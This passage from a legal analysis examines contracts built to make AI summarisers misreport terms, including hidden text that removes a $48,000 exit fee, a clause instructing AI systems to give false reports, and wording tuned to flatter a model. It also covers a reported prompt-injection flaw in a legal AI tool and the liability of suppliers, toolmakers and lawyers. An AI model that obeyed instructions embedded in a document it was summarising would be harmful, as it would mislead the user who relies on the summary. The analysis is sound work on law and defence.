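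Under Article 86, which covers deceit, a deceived party can undo the contract even if the error was not material and did not concern the contract's content, as Nogacki explains in his article for Kancelaria Skarbiec. This could help the owner in version D if the supplier deliberately used flattering language to make a model describe the exit fee as normal for the market. The owner would have understood the fee but been wrong about the market, which is an error outside the contract's content.

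The procedure is also simpler for the owner, who can undo the contract by giving the supplier written notice within a year of discovering the error, although a court may still have to decide whether the grounds existed. These two articles do not let a judge rewrite the exit clause, so they help less if the owner wants to keep the service.

Many civil-law countries also impose liability for misconduct during negotiations. Kessler and Fine (1964), in *Culpa in Contrahendo, Bargaining in Good Faith, and Freedom of Contract*, observed that the common law seemed to have no counterpart to the German version of this doctrine. The Polish version, in article 72, covers negotiations that breach good customs, and Nogacki suggests that it could apply to manipulated contracts. But article 72 compensates people for losses they suffered because they expected a contract, so it fits a collapsed deal better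 than one the owner signed and now wants to leave.

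## Unconscionability when the drafter exploits the reader's tool

An owner who cannot prove deception can still ask a court to refuse to enforce the exit fee on the ground that it is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. This defence does not require a false statement or an intent to mislead but, unlike a fraud claim, it normally requires the owner to show that the fee itself is harsh.

### Unfair process and unfair terms

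Under section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that most US states have adopted, a judge who finds a contract or clause unconscionable can refuse to enforce the whole contract, enforce it without the clause, or limit the clause's effect (Nebraska Legislature, *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-302*, 1963). Section 2-302 covers sales of goods, but section 208 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* gives nearly the same rule for contracts in general, including contracts for services.

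The statute does not define "unconscionable". The official comment, which the D.C. Council (1963) publishes with its version of the statute, describes the aim as preventing "oppression and unfair surprise", and adds that courts should not rearrange a deal merely because one side had more bargaining power. In 1967 the legal scholar Arthur Leff divided the doctrine into procedural unconscionability, which concerns how the drafter obtained the signature, and substantive unconscionability, which concerns the terms themselves. Courts still use this division.

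The leading case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), with an opinion by Judge Skelly Wright. Ora Lee Williams had bought household goods on instalments from a store in Washington since 1957. An obscure clause spread each payment over everything she was still paying for, so she owned none of it until she had paid for all of it. In 1962, when she owed only $164, the store sold her a stereo for $514.95, knowing that she was supporting herself and seven children on $218 a month from the government. When she missed payments, the store tried to take back everything she had bought since December 1957.

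Wright described unconscionability as the lack of a meaningful choice, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other side. He said a court should ask, among other things, whether the drafter had hidden important terms "in a maze of fine print". His court held only that judges had the power to declare the store's contract unconscionable, and it sent the case back for the trial court to find the facts. Judge Danaher dissented. He thought Williams had known exactly where she stood, and he worried about the effect on thousands of other credit sales.

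Courts usually require some unfairness in both the process and the terms, but some use a sliding scale, on which the more unfair the process is, the less unfair the terms need to be, and vice versa. California's Supreme Court applied this approach to an arbitration agreement in February 2026. According to Proskauer's *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan, Inc* (2026), Evangelina Yanez Fuentes received the agreement with her job application, in tiny type so blurry that it was nearly unreadable. She lost the job after going on leave for cancer treatment, and when she sued, the employer asked the court to send her case to arbitration.

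The court held that illegible print makes the process unfair but does not make a fair term unfair, as Ettinger (2026) explains in *Supreme Court says an illegible contract term might not defeat arbitrability*. Because the print was bad, however, the court told the lower courts to examine the terms closely for one-sidedness and read anything ambiguous against the employer (quoted in GMSR's *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan, Inc*). The Chief Justice dissented, objecting that the parties had litigated for more than five years and were no closer to an answer.

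Corrupting the owner's summary is much like blurring the print. It should make a judge examine the $48,000 exit fee more closely, but it does not make the fee excessive.

### Exploiting a summariser as unfair surprise

LawShelf's *Unconscionability*, a teaching text, defines unfair surprise as the inclusion of a term that the drafter knows the other party does not expect and will not notice. Hiding text to keep the fee out of the summary, as the supplier does in version B, fits this definition well.

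One of the cases in the official comment also supports the owner. A ketchup buyer had agreed to a time limit for complaints, but a Utah court refused to apply it to defects that only a microscope could reveal. A judge could likewise refuse to blame the owner for missing text that no ordinary reading would reveal. The supplier would answer that an ordinary reading of Schedule 3 would have revealed the fee.

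A better comparison may be a buyer who depends on someone else's language. PastPaperHero's *Frostifresh Corp. v. Reynoso* summarises a 1966 New York case in which a seller negotiated the sale of a refrigerator in Spanish and then presented a contract in English. The trial court found the contract unconscionable and limited the seller roughly to what the appliance had cost it, less the $32 the buyers had paid. An appeal court later allowed a reasonable profit as well. The seller knew its customers could not read the contract. The owner dealing with the supplier can read English, so the argument must depend more on the hidden text as evidence that the supplier expected the owner to rely on a machine and set out to exploit that.

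In version C, the clause addressed to AI systems is a term of the contract, so a judge could strike it out. In *Sanchez v. Valencia Holding Co.* (2015), the California Supreme Court included terms that "impair the integrity of the bargaining process" among those that may be unconscionable. A clause ordering false reports about the contract seems to qualify. But striking it out after the owner has signed achieves nothing, because the clause has already helped mislead the owner and the fee remains. The owner needs the judge to treat the clause as evidence of how the supplier obtained agreement to the fee.

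Version D most resembles *Walker-Thomas*, where the harm also came from visible wording whose effect was hard to work out. The owner could argue that the special meaning of "Charges" would surprise a person, without mentioning AI at all. The false summary helps only a little, by showing that another reader understood the clause the same way. The instruction in *Fuentes* to read ambiguities against the drafter may not help, since the definition is clear once someone finds it.

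If the contract states the fee plainly and the summary reports it correctly, there is no surprise. The owner would then have to rely on oppression, meaning that the firm had no real choice, and even a harsh fee might stand.

### When $48,000 is too much

*W. L. May v. Philco-Ford*, a 1975 Oregon decision, gives a useful test for the fee. According to OregonLaws' *Unconscionable contract or clause*, to be unconscionable the term must have had no reasonable relationship to the business risk and been so one-sided as to be oppressive.

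Suppose the supplier spends $54,000 installing equipment and recovers it at $1,500 a month over the three-year term. If the customer leaves after four months, the supplier is $48,000 short, which is exactly the amount of the fee. If the customer leaves after 30 months, the shortfall is only $9,000, and the fee is more than five times the loss. If the supplier installs nothing and can easily replace the customer, the fee bears little relation to any loss.

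Courts judge fairness as of the day the parties signed. The owner therefore cannot argue that the fee became unfair when the firm's sales collapsed or a cheaper supplier appeared. But anyone could have seen at signing that a flat fee would be excessive near the end of the term, which counts in the owner's favour. A judge might use the third statutory option and limit the fee to the unrecovered cost.

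The owner's alternatives also matter. If other suppliers offered monthly contracts at a higher price, the owner could have paid more for the freedom to leave, so accepting the fee looks like an ordinary trade. If every supplier in the area charged a similar fee, the owner had less choice, but a common fee may also look commercially normal. The owner's experience affects how readily a judge will accept that the fee was a surprise. A judge would expect a purchasing manager who negotiates such contracts every month to look for an exit fee, but might not expect the same of someone running a bakery.

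The following outcomes are estimates, because no court has decided such a case:

| Fee compared with the supplier's likely loss | The owner's position | How the supplier presented the fee | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About equal | Little experience, few alternatives | Hidden text removed it from the summary | The fee stands, unless the owner proves fraud |
| Several times higher | Experienced, with good alternatives | Plain wording and a correct summary | The fee probably stands |
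| Several times higher | Little experience, few alternatives | Plain wording and a correct summary | Uncertain |
| Several times higher | Little experience, few alternatives | Hidden text removed it from the summary | A judge may well strike out or reduce the fee |

In the first row, the supplier behaved badly but still keeps the fee. The owner should argue misrepresentation, because that claim does not depend on how harsh the term is.

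### Why businesses rarely succeed

According to NYSBA's *The Courts and Contracts*, New York's unconscionability doctrine exists partly to stop sophisticated parties from exploiting less sophisticated ones. A business seeking relief therefore first has to persuade the court that it is the less sophisticated party. It also has to show more than a difference in size, because the official comment rules out relief for superior bargaining power alone. Courts also have no agreed way to measure bargaining power.

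The size of the business does not determine whether a term is unconscionable. *Consumer Protection and the Illusory Promise of the Unconscionability Defense* (Zipursky and Takhshid, 2025) describes a landscaper who rented a small loader in Arkansas. He said nobody had warned him to use it only on level ground. It overturned on a slope and severely injured his spine. The rental contract excluded the company's liability, and in 2005 the state's highest court upheld the exclusion, mainly because he had signed it and there was no gross inequality of bargaining power. The small firm's owner is in a similar position, except that only money is at stake.

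Some businesses do win unconscionability claims. In *A&M Produce Co. v. FMC Corp.* (1982), a California court refused to enforce terms, printed on the back of a form, that protected the seller of a tomato-sorting machine. The buyer was a farming company, but it was new to tomatoes and had relied on the seller's expertise. An owner buying an unfamiliar service could make the same argument.

Many judges trust competition to control harsh terms. *Abuse of Contract* (Cherry, 2026) quotes *IFC Credit*, a 2008 federal appeals decision, which reasoned that in a competitive market "onerous terms just lead to lower prices." Competition has this effect only if enough customers know about the terms. Customers whose summaries wrongly say that leaving is free will not ask for a discount in return for the exit fee. Manipulating summaries therefore weakens one of the main reasons for enforcing standard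 forms as written.

### Nogacki's "technical unconscionability"

Nogacki proposes the label "technical unconscionability" for exploiting technical weaknesses in the tools the other side uses to analyse a contract. In his article for Kancelaria Skarbiec, he argues that obtaining a term this way is surprise "in the most literal sense the doctrine has ever been offered". He thinks the doctrines already exist and only the name is missing.

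The name could draw a judge's attention to what the supplier did. A judge who has never used a summariser might otherwise treat a false summary as the owner's own problem. The name may also help the owner present the right evidence. Section 2-302 lets both sides offer evidence about a clause's commercial setting, purpose and effect, and the owner could show the effect by running the summariser repeatedly with and without the suspect text.

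A separate legal rule against exploiting the reader's tool would add little. If "exploiting" requires the supplier to know what its text will do, fraud and concealment already cover most of the conduct and give the owner a remedy even when the fee is reasonable. If it requires no knowledge, the supplier could be at fault for any clause that some model misreads, even in a contract that nobody manipulated.

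That leaves a fairly small group of cases, mostly in version D, in which the fee is harsh, the wording is misleading and the owner cannot prove that the supplier knew its effect on summarisers. Ordinary unfair surprise can already cover them, because a judge may find a process unfair without proof of fraud. Arguing unconscionability would give the owner one practical advantage, because a clause confirming that the owner relied on no outside statement is aimed at misrepresentation claims and does not make an oppressive fee fair.

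The unconscionability label also fits poorly with Nogacki's own account of the danger. On that account, manipulation affects the assessment of borderline clauses rather than grossly unfair ones, and unconscionability normally applies only to the latter.

### Public policy instead of a shocked conscience

Zipursky and Takhshid think consumer advocates rely on unconscionability too much. Under the traditional doctrine, a court asks whether enforcing a particular bargain would shock the conscience. Many standard terms harm each customer only slightly, even though the total harm is large, so a court looking at a single case finds nothing shocking.

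Zipursky and Takhshid's main example is *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Vincent and Liza Concepcion had to pay $30.22 in tax on a phone advertised as free, and their contract barred class actions. California treated many such bans as unconscionable, but the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode the state's rule. Zipursky and Takhshid disagree with the outcome but agree with the Court that California's rule was a policy about consumer contracts in general, since losing the right to join a class action over $30 is not a serious personal wrong.

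They want courts to say openly that some terms are void because they harm the public. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's highest court refused to let a hospital exclude liability for its staff's negligence. The court considered the importance of the service and the patient's dependence on the hospital, without requiring the patient's own bargain to be shocking. The dissenting judge in the Arkansas case wanted the court to ask, similarly, what happens if companies that rent out dangerous machines never answer for the injuries.

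This approach suits clauses addressed to machines better than unconscionability does. A court could hold that no contract may instruct AI systems to misreport its terms, because such instructions make summaries unreliable for everyone. It would not have to decide whether the $48,000 fee was harsh. To help the owner, though, the court would also have to refuse to enforce any term the instruction was meant to conceal. If it only struck out the instruction, the fee would survive.

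One objection is that "public policy" is vague. Freedom of contract is also a public policy, and legislatures may be better placed than courts to choose between policies. Zipursky and Takhshid answer that the phrase covers many specific reasons, and that the *Restatement* allows courts to find those reasons in the public welfare as well as in legislation.

In *Upgrading Unconscionability*, Boliek (2021) studies more than 7,000 court decisions and argues that unconscionability can protect consumers from abusive digital contracts if courts apply it correctly. Bar-Gill (2025), who helped write the *Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, also favours forceful rules on unconscionability and deception. Zipursky and Takhshid fear that the Restatement's heavy reliance on unconscionability will leave consumers with less protection, since many judges will continue to look for something shocking.

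### Penalties for using bad terms

Refusing to enforce a term also does little to deter suppliers from using it. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *Deterring Unenforceable Terms* that some statutes penalise particular terms, but contract law has no general penalty beyond non-enforcement. Suppose 100 customers leave early and the supplier demands $48,000 from each. If five go to court and win, while the others pay, the supplier forgoes $240,000 in exit fees and collects $4.56 million.

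Cherry wants to change that calculation with a new claim for "abuse of contract", modelled on the existing claim for abusing court procedures. Customers could sue online retailers that use overreaching terms to frighten people out of asserting their rights, and no contract could waive the claim. Her main example is Jeffrey Piccolo, whose wife died of an allergic reaction after eating at a restaurant in a Disney complex in Florida. When he sued, Disney argued that he had to arbitrate because he had once signed up for a free trial of its streaming service. It withdrew the argument after a public outcry.

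The small firm's case would not fit this claim well, because the firm is dealing with a supplier, not an online retailer, and the supplier's hidden command was meant to conceal a term, not to frighten anyone. A wider version of the claim could make the command itself wrongful and award damages even when the fee is reasonable. Legislators or judges would then have to define which text is covered. That would be easy for a command to misreport the contract but hard for a flattering description.

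Cherry also wants courts to make more use of fraud in the inception, a defence for people tricked about what they are signing. It goes back to *Thoroughgood's Case* (1582). A landlord who could not read wanted to forgive the rent that his tenant, William Chicken, owed him. He relied on a bystander, who explained the document wrongly. It actually gave Chicken the property. Chicken then sold the property to an innocent buyer, but the court still decided for the landlord.

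A broad reading of the case would help the owner even in version A, where the summariser takes the place of the mistaken bystander. But the modern defence generally protects only signers who had no reason to know what the document was. The owner could read and knew that it was a three-year supply contract.

### Contracts as products

A more radical proposal is to treat mass-produced contracts like mass-produced goods. A person buying a car cannot inspect the factory or negotiate the design, and courts gradually stopped expecting buyers to do so. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let the buyer of a car with a defective wheel sue the manufacturer, although he had bought the car from a dealer. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), New Jersey's highest court refused to let small print exclude the warranty on a Plymouth that had veered into a wall ten days after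 its purchase.

Supporters of the contracts-as-products argument say that loans, insurance policies and similar deals are products, and that the defect can lie in the contract. They would have courts presume that the process behind every standard consumer contract was unfair, and concentrate on the terms. Courts would test those terms against duties such as good faith and fitness for purpose, which the drafter could not exclude in the small print.

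A consumer in the owner's position would then not have to prove that hidden text had corrupted a summary, because the court would presume an unfair process. The comparison with products also suggests a new kind of defect. If a supplier knows that most of its customers rely on AI, a contract that popular summarisers regularly misread may be unfit for its ordinary use. But an update may cause summarisers to misread wording they previously handled well, so it would be fair to call the contract defective only if the supplier had learned of the errors and kept using the same wording.

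### European rules on unfair and unclear terms

Fairness in European Union consumer law already depends mainly on the content of the terms. Under the 1993 directive on unfair terms (93/13/EEC), a term that the parties did not individually negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. The consumer does not have to prove surprise or oppression separately.

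Courts can use the directive to review the price or main subject of a contract only if the drafter did not express them in plain, intelligible language. In *Kásler* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that the language must be grammatically correct and must also allow an average consumer to work out the economic consequences. The promise in version D that customers can leave "without paying any Charges" would probably fail that test. If the meaning is in doubt, the consumer gets the more favourable reading.

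The directive also addresses part of Wilf-Townsend's problem. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the Court of Justice held that national judges may not rewrite an unfair term to make it fair, because businesses would then risk little by using unfair terms. An American judge could reduce the $48,000 fee to $9,000, while a European judge who found the same clause unfair would normally have to disregard it altogether.

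The small firm could not use the directive, which protects only individuals acting outside their trade or profession. Some countries go further than the directive. German courts can review standard terms between businesses, and a term does not become part of the contract if it is so unusual that the other side had no reason to expect it.

Polish and German law also have rules against exploitation that apply to businesses and are closer to Nogacki's idea. Since 2022, article 388 of the Polish Civil Code has covered exploiting the other party's insufficient understanding of what the contract is about. Nogacki argues that this describes a party whose tool has misread a clause. Section 138(2) of the German Civil Code covers exploiting inexperience or poor judgement, but Open Casebook explains that the exploiter must know of the weakness, or wilfully ignore it, and intend to exploit it. Both rules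 also require a badly unequal exchange, so they wouldn't cover a supplier that hid a reasonable fee either.

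## What toolmakers and lawyers may owe the misled reader

The owner may seek compensation from the toolmaker, or from a lawyer if one was involved, when it cannot recover its loss from the supplier. The supplier may be insolvent, or the owner may be unable to prove how the supplier's file affected the summary. In version A, the supplier did nothing wrong, because the summariser erred on a clean contract.

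### What the toolmaker promised

The owner's contract with the toolmaker probably offers little recourse. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual ChatGPT users outside Europe, OpenAI provides the service "as is". Users rely on its output at their "sole risk" and agree to check it for accuracy and not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI excludes liability for indirect losses and caps other liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous 12 months. An owner paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, or 0.5% of the $48,000 exit fee. Most disputes go to individual arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days. OpenAI's separate *Business Terms* also make business customers "solely responsible" for evaluating output.

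Legal tools have similar terms. Clio, which sells software to law firms, recently bought vLex, the company behind the research assistant Vincent. Clio's *UK Terms of Service* (2026) limit use to legal professionals and people they supervise, so the owner could not sign up alone. Clio disclaims liability for any obligations subscribers owe their clients, and it "does not review or pre-screen Content" (whatever subscribers upload). That second clause probably concerns unlawful uploads and does not rule out automatic checks for hidden text, but a lawyer who uploads the supplier's contract would struggle to argue that Clio had promised to screen it. Clio's terms may not govern Vincent, because vLex has its own *Terms and Conditions* (2024).

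California law, which governs OpenAI's terms, limits these protections. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code prevents companies from contracting out of responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's Supreme Court applied the section to clauses that only cap damages, but left room for caps on damages for ordinary breaches of contract. The owner could also cite *Tunkl*, the hospital case, but that argument is weaker here because a patient depends on a hospital far more than someone who can read English depends on a summariser.

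### Carelessness and purely financial loss

The owner might instead claim that the toolmaker was negligent, for example because it fed the model the text layer without comparing it with the visible page. Foley, a US law firm, thinks it is unclear whether failing to test a model against prompt injection would count as negligence, fall under product liability or need new law. The toolmaker could not easily call the danger unforeseeable, because Bush and Gray note that the security organisation OWASP ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language model applications in 2025.

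The main obstacle is the economic loss rule, which generally prevents people from recovering purely financial losses caused by negligence. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), California's Supreme Court applied the rule to reject a borrower's claim that his bank had carelessly handled his requests to change his loan. One reason for the rule is that people with a contract can decide in advance who bears such losses. The owner and the toolmaker have done so, on terms that favour the toolmaker.

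Negligent misstatement is an exception. Under section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their transactions can be liable for their financial loss. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), public weighers overstated the weight of a shipment of beans, and the buyer overpaid. New York's highest court held the weighers liable to the buyer, even though the seller had hired them. The owner has a closer relationship with the toolmaker than that buyer had with the weighers.

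A toolmaker may reply that its staff never saw the contract and that the model produced the statement. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, which denied responsibility for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and did not expect the customer to check one part of the airline's website against another.

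However, Air Canada knew its own fares, whereas the toolmaker knows only what is in the supplier's file. The bigger difficulty is that a court would need a good reason to call the owner's reliance on the output justified, because the owner agreed not to use it as a sole source of factual information and then signed a three-year contract based on it.

### What the Vincent flaw shows about fault

A negligence claim would also depend on what the toolmaker knew about a weakness and how quickly it acted. After PromptArmor's researchers produced the fake login page in Vincent, they told vLex privately, and vLex repaired the flaw before PromptArmor published its account. PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* says an attacker could also have acted in a lawyer's account and reached sensitive client data, and that the harm could have recurred whenever someone reopened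 a stored chat.

If an attacker had used the flaw against a law firm before PromptArmor reported it, the firm would have had to show that a careful toolmaker would have found it unaided. Once vLex had the report, it could no longer plead ignorance, and a long delay in fixing the flaw would have strengthened the case of anyone harmed in the meantime. vLex fixed the flaw quickly, which is good evidence of reasonable care after the report but doesn't prove that it tested the product properly before release.

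Microsoft took longer to fix a different problem. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Varonis told Microsoft in December 2025 about flaws in the personal version of its assistant, Copilot, and that Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. A user who lost data in July would have a stronger argument that Microsoft acted too slowly, although some flaws take longer to fix than others.

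Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, someone harmed before a repair cannot use the repair to prove that the toolmaker was negligent. The rule exists so that companies do not put off repairs for fear of lawsuits. It does not exclude the researchers' warning, which can still show what the toolmaker knew.

A repair also counts in a toolmaker's favour only for the weakness it fixes. A tool that blocks fake login pages can still produce false summaries, because a false sentence about an exit fee looks like any other answer. Liu and Ming's tests of PDF processing are more relevant to contracts, and a toolmaker that ignored their findings would find it harder to defend a corrupted summary.

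PromptArmor also advised law firms to stop people uploading documents from unverified sources on the internet. Lawyers who review contracts can't avoid the same risk, because the document usually comes from the other side.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU has required makers of digital products to report actively exploited weaknesses within 24 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Such a report may leave a dated record of what a toolmaker knew, but the requirement would not cover a flaw known only from researchers' tests.

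### Whether a summariser is a product

Product liability could spare the owner from proving carelessness, but US courts have long distinguished defective products from bad information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom collectors relied on an encyclopedia, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might also be a product when it fails to do what it was designed to do.

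A summariser is software that supplies information, so both sides could cite *Winter*. The owner would call the faulty text extraction a defect in the software, while the toolmaker would call the false summary bad information. Even if the owner won that argument, an unwanted bill would generally fall outside US product liability, which covers injury to people and damage to other property.

The European Union has settled part of this question by statute. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Software counts as a product. The preamble to an earlier text of the same law, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), confirms that this includes cloud services and AI systems, but that information does not count as a product.

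The directive deals with security flaws in some detail:

- A product can be defective because of a cybersecurity weakness.
- A manufacturer that still controls its software can be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update.
- An attacker's part in the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the injured person's own carelessness can.
- Warnings do not make a defective product safe, and no contract can exclude liability.
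- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely.

If these rules covered the exit fee, the toolmaker could not rely on its "sole risk" clause or blame the supplier. But only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work. Under the preamble, "pure economic loss" alone does not create liability, so a claim by a consumer who signed a private contract because of a false summary would also fail. A claimant can recover a financial loss only if it results from one of the listed kinds of damage, as the cost of restoring family photographs erased by faulty software would.

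Even an attack through the Vincent flaw would mostly fall outside the directive, because lawyers use their data for work and the preamble distinguishes a data leak from data destruction. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out the same gap for AI agents that handle money, and reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details.

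Member states cannot add to the directive's list of damage, but the directive leaves other claims under national law intact. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

The European Commission had also proposed a directive on AI liability, which would have made fault easier to prove under national law. That could have helped people recover financial losses in countries whose law covers them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted AI liability rules and the centre-right opposed more regulation.

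### False claims about the tool

A toolmaker may disclaim accuracy in its terms but promote it in its advertising. Clio advertises Vincent as "authoritative" and "3.7x more reliable than leading LLMs". A court would probably treat the first claim as ordinary sales talk, but the second is testable. But the figure might be accurate for honest documents without measuring reliability on manipulated ones. The owner would have a better case against a toolmaker that had falsely claimed to detect hidden text.

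US regulators have already acted against false claims about legal AI. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its service performed like a human lawyer. The company paid $193,000. Private parties cannot sue under the federal statute, so the owner would have to sue under a state deceptive-advertising law or for fraud.

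Fraud matters most because it can defeat the disclaimers. CMS's *LLM let you down?*, which discusses English law, explains that software contracts often exclude nearly all other liability but cannot exclude liability for fraud. The law firm expects few customers to find a statement that the seller knew was false. It thinks future claims will rely on implied representations, where a seller's half-truths or silence suggest something the seller knows is untrue. Investors have made this argument about complex financial products, though the claim CMS cites, against Credit Suisse, failed at trial.

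### The supplier's lawyer

Lawyers follow state rules that are mostly based on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Several of the rules that Bush and Gray discuss concern litigation. The main ones for contracts are Rule 4.1, which forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person while representing a client, and Rule 8.4(c), which forbids dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation.

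A lawyer who plants a fake clause for the owner's software to read has probably broken both Rule 4.1 and Rule 8.4(c). The lawyer might argue that software is not a "third person" under Rule 4.1, but Rule 8.4(c) prohibits deceit without specifying who must be deceived. It would also prohibit a hidden command to omit the fee, even though the command states nothing false. A visible instruction to report something false is nearly as hard to defend.

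Version D is harder. Lawyers may bargain hard, and they generally have no duty to explain their client's contract to the other side. But the official comment on Rule 4.1 treats a partly true but misleading statement as a possible misrepresentation. Defining "Charges" narrowly out of caution is not dishonest, but a lawyer who tested definitions on summarisers until the fee disappeared from the summary would have trouble explaining why they did so.

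The lawyer may also discover that the supplier's sales staff added the hidden text. Rule 4.1(b) requires the lawyer to disclose this if necessary to avoid assisting a client's fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality forbids it. If confidentiality does forbid disclosure, the lawyer may have to withdraw. These rules do not apply if the sales staff never involved a lawyer. Bush and Gray make this point about business counterparties generally.

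If a drafting model added the text without the lawyer noticing, Rule 4.1 does not apply, because the lawyer did not know, and dishonesty would be difficult to prove. But the lawyer may have failed the supplier by sending out an unchecked file that lets the customer escape the contract.

A lawyer's breach of a professional rule does not by itself entitle the owner to compensation. The owner could sue the supplier's lawyer for fraud, but usually not for careless drafting, because the lawyer normally owes a duty of care to the supplier rather than the owner.

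### When the owner's lawyer relies on a summary

The owner's own lawyer owes much more. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes keeping up with the risks of relevant technology. Bush and Gray think that if a lawyer used no safeguards and a prompt injection misled their AI tool, the lawyer may have breached this rule, along with Rules 5.1 and 5.3 on supervision.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, explains how the rules of professional conduct apply to lawyers' use of generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of a tool's limits, and how much of its work they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer using a tool to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if they have tested it on a smaller set, compared its summaries with the documents and found them accurate.

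That advice does not excuse a lawyer the owner hires to review a single contract. The $48,000 appears in all four versions, so anyone who read the contract properly would find it. A lawyer who read only the summary and approved the deal was probably negligent, whether or not the tool screened for manipulation.

Screening matters more in bulk work. Suppose the owner is buying another business and asks a lawyer to review its 400 contracts, and someone has manipulated one of them. If the lawyer reads a random 40, there is a 10% chance that the sample includes that contract. The other summaries may all be accurate, so a sample that misses it would make the tool look reliable. The approach in Opinion 512 measures a tool's ordinary errors, so it may miss a document that someone wrote to fool the tool.

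Courts usually judge lawyers by what reasonably careful lawyers do, so an omission is hard to call malpractice when most of the profession shares it, and most lawyers may not yet screen for hidden text. But common practice is not always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind. Courts apply this reasoning less readily to professionals, but the argument for applying it to screening is getting stronger because the court cases have publicised the danger and Heimann's tests suggest that good screening is cheap.

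Lawyers can take some precautions without special software. Bush and Gray suggest selecting all the text in a document to reveal any hidden by its colour, or pasting it into a plain text editor. Pasting would also reveal the stored "Delaware" behind a visible "Maryland", but only if the lawyer compared the pasted text with the page. Lee and Wood advise asking vendors what their tools remove from a file, what they flag and whether they log those flags. A lawyer who never asked would find it hard to justify assuming that the tool screened anything.

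Lawyers cannot protect themselves the way toolmakers do. Under Rule 1.8(h), a lawyer may not limit malpractice liability in advance unless another lawyer represents the client in making that agreement. A lawyer can agree to a narrower job, such as checking only the renewal terms, if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. Otherwise the lawyer remains fully exposed to the client's claims, and the toolmaker's terms make it hard to recover the loss from the toolmaker.

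The owner would also have to prove that careful work would have changed the result. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), a couple blamed their lawyer for bad terms in the sale of their company, and California's Supreme Court required this proof in malpractice claims over business deals as well as lawsuits. Suppose the owner left after a year and, with a proper warning, would have chosen a rival charging $500 more a month. The rival would have cost $6,000 more over that year, which reduces the loss from the mistake to $42,000.

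### How the lawyer's mistake affects the claim against the supplier

Ordinary agency law treats a client as knowing what their lawyer learns while working for them. If the lawyer saw the exit fee and forgot to mention it, the supplier can argue that the owner knew about the fee and so was not deceived.

If the lawyer read only the corrupted summary, the lawyer had no such knowledge to attribute to the owner. The supplier would argue that the lawyer had reason to know of the fee because it was in Schedule 3. But in *Scion*, the court corrected the contracts despite the lawyers' misplaced paragraph, and a party that deliberately deceives someone usually cannot rely on the victim's carelessness. The lawyer's mistake weakens the owner's case more if the supplier did not intend to mislead anyone, because a court may then expect a business with a lawyer to find a plainly stated fee.

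The lawyer might argue that the supplier's deliberate fraud breaks the link between the poor advice and the loss. That argument is unconvincing when the client hired the lawyer partly to guard against misleading terms. Under section 449 of the torts *Restatement*, another person's wrongdoing does not excuse someone who was careless in failing to guard against it.

The owner can therefore pursue both the supplier and the lawyer, but has to argue that trusting the summary was reasonable in the first claim and careless in the second. Both can be true, because courts hold a lawyer to a professional standard but forgive some carelessness in the victim of a misrepresentation. The owner cannot collect the same $48,000 twice. If a court undoes the contract and cancels the fee, the claim against the lawyer may be limited to the cost of getting out of the contract.

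## Who should bear the loss, and how screening changes the answer

Courts will probably divide these losses using rules they developed for human readers. Those rules may or may not encourage the right people to prevent the losses, depending on who could have prevented each loss and at what cost.

### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, argued that for harms such as accidents and pollution, economic efficiency suggests putting the cost on whoever "can most cheaply avoid" it. If nobody can tell who that is, the cost should go to the party that can most easily find that person and pay or persuade them to act.

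For hidden text (version B) and clauses addressed to AI systems (version C), the supplier can clearly avoid the loss most cheaply, because it only has to leave the text out. Even if its drafting model added the text without being asked, software could check each outgoing file for a few cents. If the supplier doesn't help, the owner or the toolmaker has to search every incoming contract for a trick that very few contain.

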